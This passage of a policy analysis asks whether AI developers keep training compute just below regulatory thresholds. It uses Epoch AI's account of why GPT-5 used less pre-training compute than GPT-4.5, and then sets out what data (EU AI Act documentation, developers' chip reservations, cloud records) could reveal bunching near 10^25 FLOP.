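Even a clear fall in training compute may be unrelated to regulation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend.

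OpenAI's decision could look like an attempt to stay below a legal limit, but Epoch AI explains it by the returns to post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods could cut the pre-training needed for the same performance by a factor of ten. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training.

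OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time, data and compute for experiments when Anthropic's models were already outperforming OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI doesn't mention regulation as a reason for OpenAI's choice.

The dates also make avoidance unlikely. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after the federal reporting rule at 10^26 had ended and before California adopted its own. The EU's lower threshold applied by then, but GPT-5 was probably above it.

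Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model after GPT-5 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training couldn't keep growing so fast without taking up much of the compute budget. If a legal limit had kept GPT-5's compute low, we would have no reason to expect this increase while the limit remained.

### What data would reveal bunching?

Researchers would need accurate compute totals for models on both sides of the threshold, calculated by the same method, to detect bunching. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list wouldn't include models that stayed just below 10^25 FLOP. Providers of most general-purpose models, including smaller ones, must record their training compute in technical documents that the Commission can request. The Commission could therefore look for bunching itself, except among some open models that are exempt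 from this duty.

A developer's plans would be even more useful. If it reserved enough chips for 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP but stopped training at 9.8 × 10^24, that would suggest avoidance, especially if the model was still improving and the chips then stood idle. The company might also have stopped because of a fault or a competitor's release, so researchers would need to check whether developers stopped early more often near 10^25 than near sizes where no rule begins, such as 5 × 10^24. Records from cloud providers could help check the developers' figures, as payroll records did for French firms.
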